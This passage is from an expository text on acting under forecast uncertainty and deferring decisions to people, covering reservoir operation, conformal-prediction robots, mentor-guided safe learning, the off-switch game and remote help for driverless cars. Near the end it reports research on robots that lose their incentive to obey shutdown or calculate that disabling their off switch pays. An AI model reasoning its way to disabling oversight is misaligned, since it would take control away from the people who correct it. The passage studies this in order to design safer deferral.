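Under the five-day rule in the 2020 study, which may differ in detail from the manual's, a single forecast can determine a release. If the forecast inflow exceeds 15,000 acre-feet, operators have to return the lake to the guide curve. If it exceeds 20,000, they lower the lake a further 10,000 acre-feet. They can let the lake rise again only when the forecast falls 3,000 acre-feet below the trigger, which prevents constant switching. In the simulations, this rule stored almost as much water as the capped ensemble rule with early refilling.

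A single forecast can be nearly as informative as an ensemble when its past errors are used to turn it into probabilities. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (Nath, Sow and colleagues, 2026) did this for rainfall over Africa. After recalibration, GraphCast's single forecasts were about as good overall as FGN's ensemble, although FGN was significantly better at longer range. Californian river flow may differ, but the result is consistent with the small loss from using one forecast at five days.

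The old guide curve can also serve as a backup controller. At that level operators may release up to 4,000 cubic feet per second, or about 7,900 acre-feet a day. If little water is flowing in and the river downstream has room, they can return the lake to the curve in about a day and a half, so the extra storage is reversible as long as the forecast gives that much warning.

### When all the models may be wrong

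*Escape from Model-Land* (2019), by Erica Thompson and Leonard Smith, is about making decisions when people can't take a forecast for granted. Model-land is their name for the imaginary world in which a model is true. A probability calculated there, such as one based on 8 of 50 ensemble members, may not hold in the real world.

Thompson and Smith distinguish weather-like tasks from climate-like ones. In weather-like tasks, such as forecasting ordinary inflows five days ahead, people can keep testing forecasts against new outcomes and correct them. Climate-like tasks involve conditions with no close precedent, so people have to rely on expert judgement about how the model could fail. In one of their examples, experts from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave only about a two-in-three chance that global temperature in 2100 would fall within the range containing the central 90%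 of model results.

That judgement can reverse a decision. Suppose a sea wall costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100 if the temperature exceeds the top of the range. The chance of that is 5% according to the models, below the 10% at which the wall breaks even. If the experts' one-in-three chance that the temperature falls outside the range is split evenly between the two ends, the chance is 17%, and the wall is worth building.

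The simplest way to allow for such errors is to add a margin. With a threshold of 20%, an operator whose ensemble gives 16% could add five percentage points and protect. If 16% is right, protecting wastes 4 on average. If the true probability is 25%, it saves 5 on average. If these are the only two possibilities, adding the margin is better on average when the higher figure has more than a 4/9 (about 44%) chance of being right. The cap at Lake Mendocino applies the margin to the action instead of the probability, so it limits the harm from a missed storm whatever caused the miss.

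Another approach is to look for an option that does acceptably across many futures, without saying how likely each one is. For Lake Mendocino, we can calculate how much warning operators would need to avoid a spill. Suppose they release water at the maximum permitted rate before a storm and none during it:

| Extra water stored (acre-feet) | Warning needed if the storm brings 45,000 acre-feet | Warning needed if it brings 55,000 |
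|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.9 days |
| 11,650 | 1.1 days | 2.3 days |
| 30,000 | 3.4 days | 4.7 days |
| 42,600 (the summer limit) | 4.4 days | 5.7 days |

If the owner wants to avoid a spill in both storms with only two and a half days' warning, storing 11,650 acre-feet is acceptable and storing 30,000 is not. This decision doesn't require probabilities, but someone still has to choose which storms to plan for. The dam's standard project flood, a benchmark for extreme storms, brings 98,400 acre-feet. On the same assumptions, even a lake at the old guide curve would need more than six days' warning to avoid a spill in that flood, so none of the storage levels in the table would be acceptable.

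Forecasters can also refuse to give a probability when they have no good basis for one. This keeps people from mistaking an untested 16% for a tested one, but the operator still has to act, so a range is often more useful. If experts will say only that the probability is between 10% and 40%, protection against a loss of 100 is worth buying at a cost of 5 but not at 50. The exact probability matters only if the protection costs between 10 and 40. An automatic controller also needs an instruction to follow when it has no probability, such as to switch to its backup or ask a person.

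A common objection to margins is that they are arbitrary. The example gives no reason for the operator to add five points instead of ten. The 11,650 acre-feet at Lake Mendocino is exactly a tenth of the lake's capacity, so it seems to have been chosen as a round fraction rather than calculated. A margin can also hide a preference, because an operator who fears blame for a flood more than for a shortage can defend wasting any amount of water as prudent.

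However, using a model's output unchanged also means choosing a margin of zero, which is hard to defend when the errors are known to be biased in one direction, as they were in the winter inflow forecasts. Builders can also test a margin before adopting it. The Lake Mendocino team tried midwinter limits of 83,000 and 85,000 acre-feet and found that refilling earlier in spring was the most effective way to store more water. Such tests cannot determine the right margin for a storm unlike any on record, so choosing that margin still requires judgement.

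## Handing the decision to a person

At Lake Mendocino, an engineer makes the final decision on every flood release. A policy that acts every few minutes can't consult a person each time, so its builder needs a rule for when to pass a decision to a person, which is called deferral.

### What an answer is worth

In the 10-or-6 choice, suppose the gamble's chance of success $p$ is 0.7 with probability 0.6, and 0.3 otherwise. The gamble then averages 5.4, so without advice the policy should take the safe 6. An adviser who knew $p$ would recommend the gamble 60% of the time, and following the advice would average 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 6 = 6.6. Asking is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces the reward by less than 0.6.

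Real advisers make mistakes. If the adviser identifies $p$ correctly with probability $q$, whichever value it has, following the advice gains $1.8q - 1.2$ over playing safe:

| Adviser is right | Average from following the advice | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 6.60 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 6.42 | 0.42 |
| 80% | 6.24 | 0.24 |
| 67% | 6.00 | 0 |
| 60% | 5.88 | 0 (ignore the advice) |

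A correct gamble gains 1 compared with playing safe, and a mistaken one loses 3, so the policy should ignore an adviser who is right 60% of the time, even though that is better than chance.

Delay lowers these values. If there is a one-in-three chance that the gamble will be gone before the answer arrives, a perfect adviser is worth 0.4 instead of 0.6. It matters less when the policy can use an answer many times. If $p$ stays the same for 20 choices, a perfect answer is worth 12 before the first choice and 9 after the fifth, assuming that the policy plays safe while it waits. (A policy that can safely experiment would gain part of this without asking.)

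The person's workload matters too. Suppose an adviser is right 80% of the time with 10 requests an hour, but only 70% of the time with 30. The total gain falls from 2.4 an hour to 1.8, so the extra requests do more harm than good.

An adviser may also rely on the same faulty model as the policy. Suppose that, half the time, the adviser reads the policy's forecast off a screen and recommends acting on the more probable value, 0.7. Following the advice now averages 5.82, which is worse than never asking. This adviser is still right 70% of the time, but half of the answers are based only on the forecast the policy already had.

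### Thresholds and learned rules

The simplest rule is that the policy asks a person whenever its uncertainty, such as the disagreement within an ensemble of models, exceeds a threshold. This is easy to build, but the policy will ask even when no answer could change its action, and it won't ask about errors that all the models share.

Learned deferral rules also take the person's accuracy into account. Suppose a heating policy chooses well on 70% of sunny days and 60% of windy days, while the owner chooses well on 90% and 55%. A rule that defers whenever the policy is less than 80% reliable would send the owner both kinds of day, while a learned rule would send only the sunny days, where the owner does better. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) traces this approach from work by Madras and colleagues in 2018 to recent versions for sequences of decisions, such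 as Rayan and Tewari's in 2025. These rules compare success rates learned from past cases, so they offer little guidance in situations new to both the policy and the person.

### KnowNo

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, set the trigger with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of answers with a known chance of including the right one. Their system, KnowNo, is for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. One example is "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are both on the counter. KnowNo works in four steps:

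1. A language model writes four possible next actions, and the program adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here".
2. The language model assigns a confidence to each of the five.
3. The program keeps every option whose confidence reaches a cut-off.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

The cut-off comes from calibration cases for which people have marked the right answer. Each case's score is one minus the model's confidence in that answer. Suppose there are 19 cases, and we want to keep the right answer 80% of the time. A new case of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so its score has a 16 in 20 chance of being no higher than the 16th-lowest of the 19. We therefore use the 16th-lowest score as the cut-off. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal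 Prediction* (2025) gives the general form of this chance as $k/(N+1)$ for the $k$-th lowest of $N$ scores.

If the 16th-lowest score is 0.75, the cut-off is a confidence of 0.25. With confidences of 0.55 for the plastic bowl and 0.35 for the metal one, both options are above the cut-off, so the robot asks. If the confidences are 0.90 and 0.05, the robot acts because only the plastic bowl is above the cut-off.

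This argument works even if the model's confidences are inaccurate. A worse model leaves more options above the cut-off, so the robot asks more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced their language model, PaLM-2L, with GPT-3.5, the share of correct plans still met the 85% target, but the robot needed help on 86% of tasks, up from 67%.

A set of calibration cases can be unrepresentative by chance. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and made the cut-off strict enough that, with 99% probability over the choice of cases, the robot completes at least the target share of new tasks. For a target of 85%, they set the cut-off to aim for about 89%. When a task has several steps, each calibration sequence gets the score of its worst step, so the guarantee covers the whole plan.

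They tested KnowNo on real robots:

| Test | Target | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Help needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm sorting toy food, several steps | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| The same arm without help | – | 41% | 38% | None |
| Mobile robot in a kitchen, one step | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| The same robot without help | – | 62% | 51% | None |

Help roughly doubled the arm's success, but the arm rarely finished a trial without it. The researchers had deliberately made the instructions ambiguous, so ordinary use might require less help. They also compared KnowNo with a simpler rule, which adds options in order of confidence until their total confidence reaches a limit. To get the same share of correct plans with the simpler rule, the arm needed help on 72% of its steps and in every trial.

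The kitchen robot completed 76% of its tasks, below the target of 85%. The guarantee covers the choice of plan. It assumes that the robot identifies the objects correctly and can carry out the plan, and that the person always answers correctly. If the person answered one in ten requests wrongly, the robot's share of correct plans would fall by up to seven percentage points.

New cases must also resemble the calibration cases. *DROM* (2026) describes a robot whose program was calibrated on 150 requests that all matched the robot's skills. Requests outside its abilities left no option above the cut-off, as intended. But 20% of the requests that needed several skills left exactly one option, so the program treated them as clear requests for a single skill. DROM sends unclear requests to a language model instead of a person. This saves the person's time, but KnowNo's guarantee would depend on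 that model answering correctly.

*CoFineLLM* (2025) tries to reduce requests for help by training the language model to leave fewer options above the cut-off. Its robots asked less often than those using the comparison methods.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the guarantee applies only on average across cases. A robot can meet an 85% success target while failing every time in a rare situation that makes up 5% of its work. That may be acceptable if the robot is handling toy food, but not if the rare situation involves putting a metal bowl in a microwave.

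### Asking before an irreversible mistake

An agent that learns only by trial and error can't rule out irreversible mistakes, because an untried action could be excellent or disastrous. A mentor, meaning a person or trusted program that already knows a safe way to act, can help the agent avoid such mistakes.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, combine a mentor with a form of robust policy. At each step, their agent ranks world models by their probability under its Bayesian belief. It takes the most probable models until their total probability exceeds $\beta$, then plans for the worst of them. In the example with $p$ at 0.7 or 0.3, a $\beta$ of 0.5 leaves only the more probable model, so the agent gambles. With a $\beta$ of 0.95, the agent considers both models and the gamble's worst average is 3, so it plays safe.

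By itself, such an agent might never find out that gambling is better, so it sometimes asks its mentor. It draws a world model and a model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. If the result exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses whenever the worst-case value is zero. On a scale where the highest reward is 1, the safe action is worth 0.6 and a mentor who gambles in the better world earns 0.7. With a margin drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the agent would ask about this choice at most 3% of the time.

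Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of asking falls to zero. They also prove that, with a high enough $\beta$, the agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. If the pipes in a house have never frozen, the agent will probably not be the first to make them freeze. Designers don't have to list the possible disasters in advance, although the models must be rich enough to represent them.

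The proof requires the true world to be among the agent's models, so it doesn't protect an agent that is confident in a wrong model. Cohen and Hutter can make this assumption plausible by using a vast class of models, but then no real computer can do the calculation.

Ebtekar and Cohen simplify the design. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's models allow for a large loss, $-L$. After a long run of good rewards, an untested scheme has little to gain and much to lose. The mentor takes over when the predicted value falls to −1 or below, and also at random times so that the agent can learn from the mentor. In the version for which they prove a learning rate, a random session begins at step $t$ with probability $t^{-1/3}$ and lasts $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps. With a discount $\gamma$ of 0.99, the mentor would be in control for a long time:

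| Step | Chance of starting a session | Length of a session | Share of steps the mentor controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 115 steps | 93% |
| 1 million | 1% | 230 steps | 70% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 345 steps | 26% |

A heating policy that acts every half hour would take 57 years to reach its millionth step. A builder could schedule fewer sessions, but would then lose the proven learning rate.

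*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the Bayesian belief with a measure of familiarity. The paper assumes that using the mentor's action from one situation in another adds risk at most proportional to the distance between the two. Even under this assumption, it shows that if the share of steps on which an agent asks for help falls to zero, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case.

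The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, where an answer in one section doesn't help in the others. Suppose there are 1,000 sections, and the agent can always ask a perfectly safe mentor but does so only 100 times in 100,000 decisions. It has to guess in at least 900 sections and is wrong half the time. In the proof's construction, wrong guesses can carry an average risk of catastrophe of only 0.025% each, but after about 45,000 of them, the chance of having avoided catastrophe is roughly 1 in 80,000.

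The result changes if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The agent then follows its best estimate of that policy and occasionally asks the mentor for help to improve the estimate. It also asks before taking any action that the mentor has not already recommended in a similar enough situation. Plaut and colleagues prove that, as the number of decisions grows, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of decisions on which it asks both approach zero.

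Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to agents that must also earn reward and can never start again. Over $T$ decisions, the number of requests grows no faster than about $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. If we leave out constants and logarithms, the bound allows these shares of decisions to need a request:

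| Numbers describing a situation | After 1 million decisions | After 1 billion decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |
| 50 | 87% | 82% |

These are upper limits, and Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with recorded data could lower them significantly. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It requires access to the full state and a perfect measure of how similar situations are, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor may be equally careless.

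When no mentor is available, an agent can sometimes decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies agents that can always abstain for a reward of zero. If every situation is far from anything the agent knows, it has no safe way to find out where acting would be better than abstaining.

### Doubt about the goal

The adviser in the 10-or-6 choice knows a fact about the world, the value of $p$. In the microwave example, the robot also has to find out which bowl the person means. More data or better sensors can often resolve uncertainty about the world, and in those cases a person is worth asking only if they know more than the instruments show. When the uncertainty is about the goal, the person is usually the best source and sometimes the only one.

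An ensemble of world models doesn't measure uncertainty about the goal. Suppose 50 models all predict that a heating plan will save €20 and leave a bedroom at 16 °C. Their agreement doesn't show whether the owner would accept that trade.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse this kind of doubt. A robot is considering an action worth $U$ to a person, but it doesn't know $U$. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. A rational person allows the action only when $U$ is positive, so waiting gains

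$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0),$$

which is never negative. If $U$ is 4 with probability 0.7 and −6 otherwise, acting at once averages 1.0 and waiting averages 2.8, because the person stops the harmful cases. The gain of 1.8 is the value of a perfect adviser, calculated in the same way as the 0.6 in the 10-or-6 choice.

A robot that can't learn any more about its goal can simply replace the unknown $U$ with its average. The off switch changes this because the person's decision is evidence about $U$. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the person in control, but that reason weakens as the robot becomes more certain. In the example, suppose the person makes the wrong decision in a fixed share of cases:

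| Robot's probability that the action is good | Gain from waiting for a perfect person | Error rate above which the robot should act at once |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.80 | 39% |
| 95% | 0.30 | 7% |
| 99% | 0.06 | 1.5% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

A policy is sometimes right to act without the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person is not fully rational, the robot will keep the off switch only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

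A robot that is confident and wrong may act when it should wait for a person to decide. Suppose its model gives a 99% chance that the action is good, the real chance is 70%, and the person errs 10% of the time. The robot calculates an average payoff of 3.90 for acting at once and 3.56 for waiting, so it acts without asking. At the real chance of 70%, acting averages 1.0, while waiting would have averaged 2.34.

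*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies robots that infer from a series of orders what a person wants, then do what seems best for that person. With a correct model of the person, such a robot does at least as well on average as one that follows every order, because it can correct the person's mistakes. If the model omits something the person cares about, the robot obeys less often than it should and can do worse than a blindly obedient one. For example, a heating policy that considers only warmth and cost might treat an order to stop the pump on a cheap-rate night as a mistake, when the owner gave it because they want quiet.

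Adding irrelevant features to the model had a milder effect in their study. The robot obeyed more often and still did better than a blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues therefore suggest giving a robot a model with too many features rather than too few. They also propose using the robot's response to its first order as a warning sign. A robot that acts on the preferences that best explain its orders so far should nearly always obey the first one. If it is about to disobey, its model is probably missing something, and it should become more obedient.

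Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives examples of programming errors in the robot's reward model that remove its incentive to follow a shutdown command. Carey argues for shutdown mechanisms that rely on something smaller, such as one verified module, rather than on the whole model of the person's goals being correct. The same reasoning favours a simple backup controller. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists another weakness, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already acknowledged. If the robot can learn about the goal from another source, it may do better, by its own calculation, to disable the off switch, learn, and then decide.

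Making the robot more uncertain does not fully solve the problem, because a robot that is less certain than the evidence warrants proposes worse actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows with the number of actions available.

### Driverless cars that ask for help

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven driverless-vehicle companies about the people who assist their vehicles remotely. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that a truck should remain safe even if nobody answers its request for help, for example by pulling off the freeway.

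Waymo runs a taxi service with about 3,000 cars. It told a senator that a car contacts a human agent when it meets an ambiguous situation, even if it could proceed confidently. The agent might check whether the car is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car keeps driving itself and can reject the advice. In most cases, it resolves the question before the agent answers.

The median one-way signal delay between a Waymo car and the company's support centres is 150 milliseconds for those in the US and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines. The full wait for an answer averages "a matter of seconds", so most of it probably comes from assigning and answering the request. At 50 km/h, a car travels 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds and 69 metres in five seconds. Waymo does not use these requests for help to avoid collisions.

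No company has published how often its vehicles ask a person for help, and the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that all seven companies refused to disclose it. Waymo's staffing figures give a rough upper limit. According to Waymo (2026), about 70 agents are on duty at any time, and its cars provide over 400,000 rides a week. That leaves less than 1.8 minutes of agents' time per ride, including time spent waiting for requests. If an average request took 30 seconds, the agents could handle at most three or four per ride, and the real number may be far lower.

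The senator's report also describes a Waymo car that passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended. Federal investigators found that the car had relied on incorrect information from an agent. The car can reject unsafe advice, but that did not prevent the mistake. A single incident can't show how often the agents are wrong, and nobody outside the company can calculate an error rate without knowing how many requests the agents answer.
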